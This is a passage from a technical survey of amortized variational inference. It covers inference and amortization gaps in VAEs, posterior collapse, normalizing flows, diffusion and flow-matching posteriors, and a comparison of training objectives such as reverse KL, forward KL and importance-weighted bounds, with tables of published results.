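Larger decoders seem to have more room for this kind of adjustment. Cremer and colleagues trained MNIST decoders with 0, 2 and 4 hidden layers. The variational gaps were 3.90, 1.83 and 1.63 nats, while log p(x) improved from −100.52 to −84.78 and −82.19. The more complicated decoders had simpler posteriors, contrary to what one might expect. Most of the reduction in the gap came with the first two layers, and the further reduction of 0.2 nats is not far above the uncertainty of the estimates.

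This also affects how to interpret the earlier finding that amortization causes about half or more of the inference gap in these VAEs. The decoder adapts to the variational family during training, which reduces the variational gap before anyone measures it. Cremer and colleagues offer this as one reason why the amortization gap is often larger.

### What annealing changes

Entropy annealing changes the training objective to E_q[ log p(x,z) − λ log q(z) ] and raises λ from 0 to 1, at which point the objective is the ELBO. On the two simpler datasets, λ rises over the first 400 passes through the data. While λ is small, the objective rewards a broad q only slightly, so the encoder can concentrate on codes from which the decoder reconstructs the image well.

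Without annealing, the flow-trained decoder ends up with almost Gaussian posteriors, even though the encoder could have represented much more complex ones. On MNIST, the gap of the best Gaussian is 2.73 nats, compared with 24.6 with annealing. Apparently, the complexity of the posteriors depends on what happens early in training as well as on the flexibility of the variational family.

A VAE with a smaller inference gap can still be the worse model, as happened on Fashion-MNIST. For the VAE trained with Gaussians, leaving out annealing reduced the inference gap from 7.28 to 4.34 nats, but log p(x) fell by 5.09 nats and the ELBO fell from −104.75 to −106.90. The bias in the objective can't explain this result, because the annealed VAE has the better ELBO. Training without annealing must have settled on a poorer solution.

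### Posterior collapse

In the most extreme adaptation, called posterior collapse, the model does not use the code z. The decoder produces the same distribution over x for every z, so x gives no information about z and the posterior equals the prior. An encoder that outputs the prior for every input then has an inference gap of zero. Posterior collapse is most common with autoregressive decoders, which predict each word or pixel from the previous ones and can therefore model the data well without a code.

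*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) attributes posterior collapse to the order of events in training. The log-likelihood rewards the decoder for using the code z, while the KL term pulls the model's posterior toward the encoder's output. At the start, z and the data x are nearly independent under both networks. When the decoder begins to use z, the model's posterior moves away from the prior, but the encoder lags and still outputs roughly the prior. The KL term then pulls the posterior back, and the decoder learns to ignore z.

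They observed this on artificial sequences of ten symbols, using a VAE with a single number as its code so that they could calculate the mean of the true posterior on a grid. They compared this mean with the encoder's mean for 500 sequences during training. At first, both means were near zero for all sequences. Then the posterior means spread out while the encoder's stayed near zero, and by the end the posterior means had returned to zero.

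Their remedy is to update the encoder until its ELBO stops improving before each decoder update, which takes roughly 30 to 100 steps. They return to ordinary training once the codes stop becoming more informative about the inputs, usually within five passes through the data. The table shows results on two collections of texts. The loss is an estimate of −log p(x) in nats per text. The KL divergence of q from the prior is close to zero if the model has collapsed. "Refinement" means ten gradient steps on the encoder's output for each text.

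| Training method | Yahoo: loss | Yahoo: KL from prior | Yelp: loss | Yelp: KL from prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a code | 328.0 | – | 358.1 | – |
| Ordinary VAE | 329.0 | 0.0 | 358.3 | 0.0 |
| VAE with refinement | 329.2 | 0.1 | 357.8 | 0.3 |
| VAE with extra encoder updates | 328.2 | 5.6 | 356.9 | 3.4 |
| Ordinary VAE, annealed | 328.6 | 0.0 | 357.9 | 0.0 |
| VAE with refinement, annealed | 327.2 | 5.2 | 355.9 | 2.8 |
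| VAE with extra encoder updates, annealed | 326.7 | 5.7 | 355.9 | 3.8 |

(The annealing here raises the weight of the KL divergence from the prior over the first ten passes.)

The extra encoder updates prevented collapse without any change to the architecture or objective, which is good evidence that the lag contributes to collapse. In single runs on Yelp, the KL from the prior rose from 1.1 nats with 10 encoder updates per decoder update to 3.6 with 30 and 4.2 with 50. He et al. don't think amortization itself is the problem, since the same encoder does well if it gets enough updates. In the three-part decomposition, the lag is therefore an optimization gap.

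I doubt that the lag is the only cause, though. Refinement also brings q closer to the posterior before each decoder update, but without annealing it hardly helped. Perhaps ten steps are too few when the encoder starts from the prior. And on Yahoo without annealing, the VAE that uses its code does no better than the language model that has none. If a code improves the likelihood so little, even a small pressure against using it can lead to a model that ignores it.

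Collapse can happen even with exact inference, so a better encoder cannot always prevent it. Suppose x = wz plus noise, where z is a standard Gaussian and the noise variance is fixed at 2, but the data have a variance of only 1. The model's variance for x is w² + 2, which is already too high at w = 0, so maximum likelihood sets w to zero and x does not depend on z.

Another objection is that the extra updates made training 2.2 to 3.7 times slower than for an ordinary VAE, although refinement made it 10 to 15 times slower. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) accepts the lag as the explanation but considers the extra updates too slow. It proposes a batch-normalized encoder instead, which it claims avoids the lag and trains almost as fast as an ordinary VAE.

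Giving the KL from the prior less weight throughout training can also force the model to use its code, but this does not guarantee a good model. With a weight of 0.2, that KL rose to 19.1 nats on Yahoo, and the loss rose to 332.2, which was worse than for the collapsed VAE.

### How encoder errors reach the model's parameters

Even without a collapse, an encoder that stays slightly wrong will leave the model's parameters slightly wrong. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2019), in *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference*, compare the gradients with respect to the model's parameters θ:

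```
gradient of log p(x) = E_p[ gradient of log p(x,z) ]
gradient of the ELBO = E_q[ gradient of log p(x,z) ]
```

The only difference is that the first averages over the true posterior and the second over q, so the model learns from whatever codes the encoder produces.

Rohleff and Schropp prove a bound on the resulting error for their drug models. Let δ be the distance that remains, however long training continues, between the encoder's output and the best parameters in the variational family. If δ is small enough, then near a well-behaved maximum of the ELBO, the population parameters end up within a constant times δ of that maximum. Since the ELBO is curved around its best q, the amortization gap in nats grows with δ². The bound on the parameter error is therefore proportional to the square root of the gap, so reducing the gap 100-fold reduces the bound only 10-fold.

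A small example shows the effect of the square root. Each patient has a parameter z drawn from a Gaussian with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and we measure z with noise of variance 1. The exact posterior has a mean halfway between θ and the measurement and a variance of ½. Suppose the encoder always places the mean too high by 0.1, which is an amortization gap of 0.01 nats per patient. If we repeatedly set θ to the average of the encoder's means, it settles 0.2 above the maximum likelihood estimate. With 10,000 patients the standard error of θ is 0.014, so this small gap shifts the estimate by 14 standard errors. Reducing the gap a hundredfold, to 0.0001 nats, would reduce the shift only tenfold, to 0.02.

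This error adds to the variational gap's own effect on the parameters, which was negligible for theophylline. The gradient of the log-likelihood had a size of 0.048 at the best ELBO and 3.5 where training with the encoder ended. The encoder's error therefore mattered far more than the Gaussian family, although the final log-likelihood was only 0.14 nats lower in total.

Rohleff and Schropp also found a way to keep the encoder's error out of the parameters. They draw ten samples per patient from a distribution centered on the encoder's output but with heavier tails, and weight each sample by importance before updating θ. With K samples, the remaining gradient is bounded by a constant divided by K, however well the encoder has been trained, though a better encoder lowers the constant. On theophylline the gradient fell to 0.25, and the log-likelihood matched the maximum to two decimals. The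 encoder was still about 2 nats short of the best ELBO in the family, so a model can be nearly right despite a noticeable amortization gap.

The proofs assume a model in which θ has a well-behaved best update in each round. That assumption is reasonable for a drug model with eight population parameters, but the results don't apply directly to neural decoders.

### When the model can't adapt

A small inference gap means that the network is close to the model's posterior. For a simulator with fixed parameters, that is the posterior we wanted, but a learned model may ignore disease B after training, even if the gap is small.

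A fixed model also cannot adapt to the inference network. The flow-trained MNIST decoder is similar in that it never adapted to an independent Gaussian, and the Gaussian's variational gap on it is 24.6 nats instead of 1.43. Gaps from jointly trained VAEs may therefore greatly underestimate those for simulators. They may not, though, because the flow may have encouraged unusually complex posteriors in that decoder, and some fixed models have simple posteriors. The only way to find out is to measure the gap on the simulator itself.

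## How much do richer variational families help?

If we optimize q separately for each input, a richer family can remove most of the variational gap. Cremer and colleagues did this with independent Gaussians and with a much richer family, the auxiliary flow, on the same trained decoders. The table shows the variational gaps in nats.

| Dataset | Family used to train the decoder | Best independent Gaussian | Best auxiliary flow | Reduction |
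|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | independent Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| | auxiliary flow | 24.60 | 1.44 | 23.16 |
| Fashion-MNIST | independent Gaussian | 3.06 | 1.45 | 1.61 |
| | auxiliary flow | 35.05 | 1.69 | 33.36 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | independent Gaussian | 14.75 | 3.29 | 11.46 |
| | auxiliary flow | 41.06 | 1.60 | 39.46 |

A richer variational family reduces the variational gap less when the decoder has adapted to a Gaussian during training. In practice, a network has to output the richer distribution, which makes it harder to tell where an improvement comes from.

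### Gaussians with correlations, and mixtures

The simplest extension is a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. The network outputs a mean μ and a lower-triangular matrix L, and a sample is z = μ + Lε. This would remove the 0.51-nat gap in the example with two correlated coordinates. For a 50-dimensional code, the network has to output 1,275 entries for L, compared with 50 standard deviations for an independent Gaussian. The distribution still has a single peak and can't follow a curved posterior.

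A mixture can have several peaks, and mixing two distributions that each treat A and B as independent is enough to match the fever patient's posterior exactly. The two components have equal weight. One makes A certain and gives B a probability of 1/19, and the other does the reverse. The mixture then puts probability 9/19 on A alone, 9/19 on B alone, 1/19 on both and 0 on neither, so the variational gap falls from 0.64 nats to zero.

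A mixture requires choosing the number of components in advance, and gradients can't pass through the random choice of a component. Drawing a sample from every component and weighting the results avoids the gradient problem, but it multiplies the number of decoder evaluations by the number of components.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow starts with noise ε from a simple distribution q₀ and passes it through an invertible function T. The density of z = T(ε) is

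q(z) = q₀(ε) / |det ∂z/∂ε|.

The determinant measures how much T stretches space around ε, and stretching lowers the probability density. For a general function of n variables, computing the determinant takes on the order of n³ operations, so flows use functions that make it easier to compute.

Real NVP, the type that Cremer and colleagues used, splits the coordinates into two halves. Each layer leaves one half unchanged and uses it to scale and shift the other half:

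z₁ = σ(z₂) ε₁ + μ(z₂), with z₂ = ε₂.

Here σ and μ can be any neural networks, provided σ is never zero. The matrix of derivatives is triangular, so its determinant is the product of the scales σ. The layer is also easy to invert, since computing ε₁ = (z₁ − μ(z₂)) / σ(z₂) doesn't require inverting either network.

With σ = 0.6 and μ = 0.8 z₂, this layer produces exactly the Gaussian with correlation 0.8 from the earlier example. To get its density at z = (0.8, 1), we recover ε = (0, 1), where the standard Gaussian has density 0.097. Dividing by the Jacobian determinant, 0.6, gives 0.161, which agrees with the usual Gaussian density formula. If we replace 0.8 z₂ with a curve such as z₂², the distribution bends into a banana shape. If σ grows with z₂, the distribution widens into a funnel. One layer leaves z₂ Gaussian, so the next layer swaps the roles of the two halves.

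An inverse autoregressive flow, which Kingma and colleagues introduced in 2016, scales and shifts each coordinate by functions of all earlier noise coordinates. The noise is known in advance, so one network pass produces all 50 coordinates of a sample. Going from z back to ε takes 50 passes, because each noise value depends on the ones before it. The ELBO doesn't require this inversion, since it only needs the density of q's own samples, whose noise we already know. Samples from elsewhere do require it, such as the exact posterior samples used for an upper bound on log p(x).

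### Auxiliary variables

We can also make q more flexible by adding a random variable v that the model doesn't contain. The network samples v and z together and then ignores v. The resulting distribution of z is a mixture over all values of v, possibly infinitely many, and we usually can't compute its density. Training therefore uses a "reverse model" r(v|x,z), which guesses v from z, and maximizes the bound

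ELBO − E_q[ KL( q(v|x,z) || r(v|x,z) ) ].

A poor reverse model r can cancel the benefit of the richer family. In the fever mixture, v is the coin flip that decides which disease is certain. Seeing A alone or B alone reveals the flip, and seeing both leaves it at 50:50. If r matches these probabilities, the bound equals the ELBO. If r always assigns 50:50, the bound drops by (18/19) log 2 = 0.66 nats, slightly more than the 0.64 nats gained from the mixture.

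The auxiliary flow combines both ideas by applying coupling layers to z and v together. During training on Fashion-MNIST, it had a larger variational gap than a plain flow. Cremer and colleagues attribute this to the reverse model r and suggest making it more flexible too.

### Diffusion and flow-matching posteriors

A flow-matching posterior replaces the sequence of layers with continuous movement. Arruda, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference*, describe the training procedure, which in its simplest form goes as follows:

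1. Simulate a pair (z, x) and draw Gaussian noise ε and a time t between 0 and 1.
2. Mix them into z_t = (1 − t) z + t ε.
3. Train a network u(z_t, x, t) to predict the difference ε − z.

Many different pairs of z and ε can lead to the same z_t, so the network learns the average difference at that point. To draw a posterior sample for x, we start from noise at t = 1 and follow −u back to t = 0 in small steps. Diffusion models instead learn to remove noise, but we can sample from them with the same kind of equation.

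The network no longer needs a special structure to be invertible. *Tokenised Flow Matching for Hierarchical Simulation Based Inference* (2026) notes that u only has to be continuous in t and not change too abruptly with z. With a large enough network, the family contains a close match to nearly any continuous posterior, so almost all of the remaining error is amortization gap.

This freedom makes sampling and computing densities require more computation. Arruda and colleagues' diffusion models needed more than 100 network evaluations to draw a sample. Computing a density requires following the path from z back to noise and adding up how much the movement expands or contracts space. This total replaces the log determinant. *Conditional Mean Flows* (Arruda, Hasenauer and Radev, 2026) reports single-step densities with errors comparable to those of 200-step flow matching, and Markov chain sampling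 with them ran about 200 times faster.

When we have no simulator but can evaluate p(x,z), we can train a diffusion sampler on a lower bound instead. *Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) points out that the sampler's intermediate steps act as auxiliary variables, so this bound is also looser than the ELBO.

### Flexibility or a better encoder?

Adding a flow to a VAE also adds neural networks. To see how much this matters, Cremer and colleagues trained a VAE on MNIST, discarded the encoder and kept the decoder fixed. They then trained new encoders that differed only in their variational family. These encoders had no hidden layers, so the parameters of the initial Gaussian were a linear function of the pixels.

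| | Independent Gaussian | Auxiliary flow | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| log p(x) | −84.70 | −84.70 | −84.70 |
| ELBO of the best q for each image | −86.61 | −85.48 | −85.13 |
| ELBO of the encoder's q | −129.83 | −98.58 | −97.99 |
| Variational gap (nats) | 1.91 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Amortization gap (nats) | 43.22 | 13.10 | 12.86 |

The flow reduced the inference gap by 31.8 nats, but only 1.5 came from the variational gap. The other 30.4 nats, about 95%, came from the amortization gap. A Gaussian could already fit the posteriors to within 2 nats, but the linear encoder didn't produce it. The rise in the encoder's ELBO from −130 to −98 doesn't by itself show whether the flow helped by fitting posteriors too complicated for a Gaussian or by reducing the encoder's error.

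A flow can help in this way even if every posterior is an independent Gaussian. Suppose x is uniform between −1 and 1, and the posterior has means (x², x) and standard deviations of 0.1. A linear encoder can output the second mean but not the first. Its best approximation to the first is a constant ⅓, which gives an average amortization gap of 4.4 nats. If we add a coupling layer that adds z₂² to z₁, the encoder can output means of (0, x), which the layer turns into roughly (x², x). The average gap falls to 0.7 nats. The variational gap was already zero without the coupling layer, which helps by computing the square that the linear encoder can't.

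A higher ELBO alone is therefore not enough evidence that flows help by fitting complex posteriors. In an ordinary VAE, the decoder also changes, so the improvement has three possible sources. Fitting both families to each image with the decoder fixed, as in the first table of this section, isolates the effect of flexibility.

The 95% figure should not be read as typical, because Cremer and colleagues chose a linear encoder to make the amortization gap large. The decoder had also been trained with a Gaussian encoder, which left little variational gap to remove. When they trained whole VAEs with ordinary encoders, the amortization gap was slightly higher with the auxiliary flow than with a Gaussian on all three datasets (1.41 against 1.34 nats on MNIST, and 42.12 against 37.47 on 3-bit CIFAR). On 3-bit CIFAR, the variational gap fell from 14.75 nats with the Gaussian to 1.60 with the flow,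 so the benefit there came from flexibility, although the two decoders differ.

Hidden layers also seem to be a better remedy for a weak encoder than a flow. Even with the flow, the linear encoder's amortization gap was 12.86 nats, almost ten times that of the ordinary two-layer encoder in the main MNIST experiment. (That experiment used another decoder, and Cremer and colleagues report no two-layer encoder on this one.)

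### Flows without an inference network

Agrawal and Domke (2024), in *Disentangling impact of capacity, objective, batchsize, estimators, and step-size on flow VI*, fitted a Real NVP flow to one target distribution at a time. This setting has no amortization gap, so a poor result must come from the family or the optimization. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether these flows work well, and the researchers wanted to know which of the two was responsible for poor results.

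Agrawal and Domke used synthetic targets that allow exact sampling, with strong correlations, curved shapes, funnels or heavy tails, in up to 100 dimensions. To test the variational family alone, they trained flows on huge batches of exact samples and tried many step sizes. With ten or more layers, the flows were often as accurate as a second set of exact samples. They then trained flows on reverse KL, which needs no exact samples. As they added layers, these flows approached the same accuracy. A clear gap remained only for "Funana", a mix of funnel and banana, in 100 dimensions.

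So the problem was often optimization and rarely capacity. On the 100-dimensional funnel, training with a step size of 0.01 worked well for 1,000 iterations but diverged by 10,000. Step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.001 were reliable on nearly all targets. Larger batches also made the results much more accurate by making the gradients less noisy. With enough parallel computation, the flows matched or beat leading Hamiltonian Monte Carlo methods in far fewer sequential steps, including on six real problems.

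Agrawal and Domke's measure of accuracy compares one coordinate at a time, so it can miss errors in the correlations. Their recipe doesn't suit every flow. *Empirical evaluation of normalizing flows in Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) left out the large batches and the low-noise gradient estimator they recommend, because these used too much of the computing budget for some architectures.

### Flow and diffusion posteriors on simulators

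In recent comparisons of amortized inference with simulators, flow matching and diffusion have done better than normalizing flows. *GenSBI* (2026) summarizes earlier benchmarks in which a classifier was consistently worse at distinguishing flow-matching samples from reference samples than at distinguishing normalizing-flow samples from them. It adds that diffusion can be slightly more accurate than flow matching in low dimensions, especially with few simulations, while flow matching tends to do better in high dimensions.

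Arruda and colleagues tested many variants on ten standard low-dimensional problems. The best diffusion models came first, closely followed by flow matching. The results don't show how much better either is than a normalizing flow, because each model was trained on 30 million simulations, while the normalizing-flow baseline came from an older study that used 100,000.

Their second test was a model of chemical reactions in bacteria, with 72 parameters and over 27,000 measurements. The table shows selected results on 1,000 simulated datasets. The first column gives the normalized error of the estimates, and the second gives how far the coverage of the posterior intervals is from the nominal level.

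| Method | Estimation error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, top-ranked variant | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Diffusion, network predicts a mix of noise and parameters | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Diffusion, network predicts the noise | 1.38 | 0.07 |
| Flow matching, standard | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Flow matching, more weight on low noise | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Few-step alternative (discrete consistency model) | 0.53 | 0.11 |
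| Markov chain sampling | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The second and third rows use the same noise schedule, loss and solver. We can convert either network's prediction into the other's, so in principle they can represent the same posteriors, yet one had more than three times the error of the other. The difference between diffusion and flow matching is tiny by comparison. Here, as with Agrawal and Domke's flows, training and numerical details mattered more than the choice of flexible family.

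Markov chain sampling had the lowest estimation error but the worst calibration, because the chains failed to explore the parameter space. They took about three days for a single dataset, whereas training a network and applying it to all 1,000 took less than one. (Arruda and colleagues later found that their software had not applied the loss weights as intended and had slightly altered the objective of another consistency model, so small differences between variants may not hold up.)

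### Where flexibility is not enough

Posteriors with well-separated peaks are difficult for any continuous invertible map, including flow matching. Such a map can't split a single cloud of noise into two pieces, so it has to leave a thin bridge of probability between the peaks. The bridge can be thin enough not to matter, but the map has to change very sharply there.

Missing a peak entirely is a bigger problem, since it barely changes the ELBO. *End-To-End Learning of Gaussian Mixture Priors for Diffusion Sampler* (2025) found on one target that more diffusion steps improved the ELBO but did not prevent mode collapse, in which the sampler covers only some of the peaks. The training signal matters at least as much as the variational family. Arruda and colleagues trained nine diffusion-type models on simulated pairs to infer a robot arm's joint angles from the position of its tip, and all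 nine found several distinct solutions.

Agrawal and Domke's targets each have a single peak, so their good results don't extend to targets with several peaks. They also found a remaining gap in 100 dimensions, so a family that works in ten dimensions can fall short in higher dimensions.

Flows and diffusion models of the kind described here don't apply directly to discrete latent variables such as the 600 diseases in QMR-DT. We can't differentiate with respect to yes-or-no values, so there is no determinant to compute and no smooth path from noise to a diagnosis. A single variable with few possible values needs no variational family, because we can enumerate the values. With many variables, q can predict them one at a time, each given the previous ones. For the fever patient, q would give A a probability of 53%, then give B a probability of 10% if A is present and 100% if A is absent, which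 is the exact posterior. This family can represent any dependencies between the diseases, but each sample takes 600 sequential predictions. The gradient estimates are also much noisier than those for continuous codes, so training may still leave q far from the exact posterior even when the family contains it.

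## Which training objective should the inference network use?

Most of the networks so far minimize reverse KL by maximizing the ELBO, but there are several alternatives. If the variational family contains the posterior, all of these objectives have the same optimum and differ only in how easily training reaches it. If it doesn't, the best member of the family also depends on the objective. For a fixed simulator, forward KL on simulated pairs has the strongest case. The choice is less clear for learned models and for posteriors with many separate peaks.

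The table gives each loss for one input x. As before, w = p(x,z)/q(z) is the importance weight of a sample, and w̃ᵢ is sample i's share of the total weight of k samples.

| Objective | Loss | Source of z | What we need to evaluate besides q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log q(z) − log p(x,z) | q | p(x,z), preferably with its gradient in z |
| Forward KL | −log q(z) | the model, along with x | nothing |
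| Reweighted wake-sleep | −Σ w̃ᵢ log q(zᵢ), with w̃ᵢ held constant | q | p(x,z) |
| Importance-weighted bound | −log( (1/k) Σ wᵢ ) | q | p(x,z), preferably with its gradient in z |
| Rényi bound | −log( (1/k) Σ wᵢ^(1−α) ) / (1−α) | q | p(x,z), preferably with its gradient in z |
| Trajectory balance | (log Z − log w)², with a learned Z | any broad distribution | p(x,z) |
| Log-variance | variance of log w | any broad distribution | p(x,z) |

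The Rényi bound becomes the ELBO as its parameter α approaches 1, and it equals the importance-weighted bound at α = 0. With a single sample it equals the ELBO for any α, so it needs many samples to make a difference. *Surprisal-Rényi Free Energy* (2026) proposes a related objective that interpolates between reverse KL and forward KL.

### Different answers from the same family

In the earlier example, the posterior is a Gaussian with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and q has to treat the coordinates as independent. The optimal variances for q then depend on the objective. The last column gives the variance of w/p(x), which determines how well q works for importance sampling.

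| Objective | Variances of the best q | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) | Variance of w/p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.36 | 0.51 | 1.27 | infinite |
| Rényi bound, α = ½, many samples | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | infinite |
| Forward KL | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.51 | 1.78 |
| Importance-weighted bound, very large k | 1.37 | 1.98 | 0.56 | 1.02 |

Minimizing reverse KL or forward KL leaves a variational gap of 0.51 nats when the gap is measured in the divergence being minimized, and 1.27 nats when it is measured in the other. The size of a gap therefore means little unless we know which divergence was used to measure it.

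The forward solution has the correct variance for each coordinate. *Forward Amortized Inference for Likelihood-Free Variational Marginalization* (Ambrogioni, Berezutskaya and colleagues, 2018) proves the general result that if the family treats all coordinates as independent, the exact posterior marginals minimize forward KL. However, q can still give the wrong probabilities for combinations of values, as with the fever patient.

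The difference is larger when the posterior has several peaks. Suppose it has two equal peaks, at −5 and 5, each with variance 1, and q is a single Gaussian. Minimizing reverse KL fits q to one peak and misses the other, which leaves a divergence of only log 2 = 0.69 nats. Minimizing forward KL gives q a mean of 0 and a variance of 26, which puts 30% of its probability between −2 and 2, where the posterior has about 0.1%.

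*An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) traces both failures to the samples used in training. With reverse KL, the samples come from q, so training rarely visits a peak that q has missed. With forward KL, the samples come from the posterior, and nothing directly penalizes q for putting probability where there are no samples. That probability falls only because q has to sum to one. *Learning the Universe* (2026), which infers the initial conditions of the universe, claims instead that forward KL tends to collapse onto the densest peaks and that reverse KL encourages coverage. The divergences don't imply this, although too few training samples might produce it in a very high-dimensional problem.

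### Simulated pairs and wake-sleep

Forward KL looks impossible to use, since it averages over the unknown posterior. For a single x it is indeed difficult, but averaging over all x the model can generate solves the problem:

```
average of KL(p||q) over x = E[ log p(z|x) − log q(z) ]     over pairs (z, x) from the model
                           = constant − E[ log q(z) ]
```

We draw z from the prior and x from the likelihood, then adjust the network to give that z a higher probability given x. Morris trained his diagnosis networks this way. Researchers who work with simulators call this neural posterior estimation, and it is also the "sleep phase" of the older wake-sleep algorithm. The method never evaluates p(x|z), so it works with simulators that can only generate data. It also works for discrete z, since no gradient passes through the samples.

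Its main weakness is that the network learns only from simulated inputs, which may not resemble real data. *Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (2014) therefore adds a "wake" update on real inputs. This update draws k values of z from q, weights them by importance so that they approximate posterior samples, and raises their log-probability under q. Using both updates gave the best results in the paper.

The wake update approximates forward KL, but it shares a weakness with reverse KL because its samples come from q. In the earlier two-state example, the posterior is (0.75, 0.25). If q is (0.999, 0.001) and k is 10, then 99% of updates contain no sample of the second value and make the first more probable. The other 1% raise the second value's probability by more than enough to offset this. But the average update is the same as if the second value's posterior probability were 1% instead of 25%, so q recovers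 slowly and noisily.

### Why a tighter bound can weaken the encoder's gradient

*Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) trained VAEs on the importance-weighted bound L_k instead of the ELBO and reported better generative models for the same architecture and training time. This tighter bound reduces the pressure on the decoder to simplify its posteriors, but it can make the encoder harder to train.

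As k grows, L_k approaches log p(x) whatever q is, so changing the encoder has less and less effect on it. *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better* (Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018) shows that the encoder's average gradient falls as 1/k, while the standard deviation of its estimate falls only as 1/√k, so their ratio, the signal-to-noise ratio, falls as 1/√k. For the decoder, the average gradient approaches a nonzero value, so the ratio eventually grows as √k.

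Suppose we draw 64 samples per image. Averaging 64 separate ELBO estimates makes the signal-to-noise ratio of the encoder's gradient 8 times that of a single sample. Using all 64 samples in one importance-weighted bound makes it about an eighth of the single-sample ratio, or about 64 times lower than with averaging.

The rate in k is only proven for large k, so Rainforth and colleagues tested it on a 20-dimensional Gaussian model with an exact solution. The encoder's signal-to-noise ratio followed the predicted rate even down to k = 1. With large k, the gradient estimate was about as likely to point the wrong way as the right way. More samples improve the direction of the average gradient, because for large k it points toward lower variance of the weights. (This is why the importance-weighted bound is highest at variances of 1.37 in the example above.) But in their test, the added noise outweighed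 this improvement.

They then trained VAEs on MNIST with 64 samples per image. The third method in the table trains the decoder on one 64-sample bound and the encoder on the average of four 16-sample bounds.

| Training objective | L_64 on test images | Estimate of log p(x) | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | −86.69 | −86.21 | 0.47 |
| 64-sample bound for both networks | −86.11 | −84.52 | 1.59 |
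| Separate bounds for decoder and encoder | −85.68 | −84.40 | 1.27 |

The VAE trained on L_64 did worse on L_64 than the one trained with separate bounds, which is hard to explain except by poor optimization. The improvement in log p(x) is too small to be statistically significant. Rainforth and colleagues also estimated log p(x) from 5,000 samples of each VAE's own encoder, and such estimates can be too low when the encoder is poor. The small difference for the ELBO doesn't show that it trains the best encoder, because the decoder trained with it may have learned posteriors that are easier to approximate.

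### Two replies

Tucker, Lawson and colleagues (2018), in *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives*, argue that the problem lies in the way we estimate the gradient and that the bound itself is fine. The usual estimate for the encoder's weights φ is

Σ w̃ᵢ ( (∂ log wᵢ/∂zᵢ)(∂zᵢ/∂φ) − ∂ log q(zᵢ)/∂φ ).

The second term is noisy even if q already equals the posterior, when the first term is zero. Tucker and colleagues apply the reparameterization trick from VAEs again to the second term, which changes the estimate to

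Σ w̃ᵢ² (∂ log wᵢ/∂zᵢ)(∂zᵢ/∂φ).

Both estimates have the same average, but the new one has no noise when q equals the posterior. If the weights are roughly equal, each squared share is about 1/k². The sum of k such terms has an average of order 1/k and a standard deviation of order √k/k², so the signal-to-noise ratio now grows as √k. Tucker and colleagues call their version of this argument informal, but their measurements agree with it. The new estimate requires a continuous z but takes no more computation, and it improved test results on MNIST, on OMNIGLOT, and on a task where the model fills in the bottom half of a digit from the top half.

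Finke and Thiéry (2019), in *On importance-weighted autoencoders*, think instead that the encoder should have its own objective, as in reweighted wake-sleep, because it is used during training to supply good samples for importance sampling. They show that the gradient with squared weights is, up to a constant factor, also an approximate gradient of the χ² divergence, which is the variance of w/p(x). Using w̃ᵢ instead of w̃ᵢ² gives an approximate gradient of forward KL. Researchers had already used that version, but only as a shortcut that dropped the noisy term, and Tucker and colleagues had shown that it is biased for the importance-weighted bound. Finke and Thiéry treat it as a principled estimate of the forward KL gradient instead.

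They recommend forward KL when the family is too small, because a small reverse KL does not guarantee well-behaved weights. In the Gaussian example, the weights have infinite variance under the reverse KL solution. They note that reverse KL can be preferable when the family is large enough, because it sometimes converges faster.

The experiments don't settle which view is better. In Tucker and colleagues' tests, a low-noise version of reweighted wake-sleep did best at generating MNIST digits. But the forward-KL methods did worse than the importance-weighted bound at filling in the missing halves of digits, and reweighted wake-sleep became unstable late in training. Tucker and colleagues suspect it became unstable because the two networks don't share an objective. Finke and Thiéry doubt this, because the w̃ᵢ version also has separate objectives and didn't break down where reweighted wake-sleep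 did.

### Global convergence under forward KL

Even after we choose an objective, training may get stuck in a local optimum. *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (McNamara, Loper and Regier, 2025) proves that forward KL avoids this under certain conditions.

The first concerns the best output for each input. Gaussians and many other common families are exponential families, whose densities have the form

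log q(z) = η·T(z) − A(η) + (a term without η).

For a one-dimensional Gaussian, T(z) consists of z and z², and η contains the matching coefficients. Up to a constant, forward KL is then A(η) − η·E_p[T(z)]. The second derivative of A is the variance of T(z), which is positive, so forward KL is convex in η and has at most one minimum. Averaging over inputs preserves convexity, so at most one function from inputs to η minimizes the average. The negative ELBO is generally not convex in η, even for Gaussians.

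The second step deals with the network's weights, because the loss is not bowl-shaped in them. But as a network gets wider, each weight needs to move less during training, and the network behaves more like a linear function of its weights. In the limit of infinite width, gradient descent on the weights acts like descent on the function itself, which leads to the single minimum. For any ε, the loss of an infinitely wide network is within ε of the lowest possible value after enough training.

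The main assumptions are:

- The variational family is an exponential family, and a best function exists that the limiting network can represent.
- The network has one hidden layer, with suitable initial weights, and its width goes to infinity.
- Inputs lie in a bounded, closed region, and the loss gradients stay bounded during training.
- The "neural tangent kernel", which describes how an update on one input changes the outputs for others, is positive definite in the limit.
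- Training follows the exact gradient in continuous time, averaged over everything the model can generate.

Under these assumptions, the average amortization gap in forward KL shrinks to ε, but the variational gap stays the same. The average is over simulated inputs, so the gap on a rare input can still be large. The theorem also doesn't give the network width needed for a desired accuracy. In a test where the network inferred a single angle, 1,024 hidden units were enough for it to behave almost exactly like its linear approximation, but a harder problem might require many more.

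The experiments go beyond these conditions. In one, the network had to locate five labeled cluster centers. Any labeling of the centers fits the data equally well, but the prior fixes their order, so only one is right. Networks trained on the ELBO got the order right in 2 or 3 of 100 runs, depending on how the Gaussian was parameterized, while those trained on forward KL got it right in all 100.

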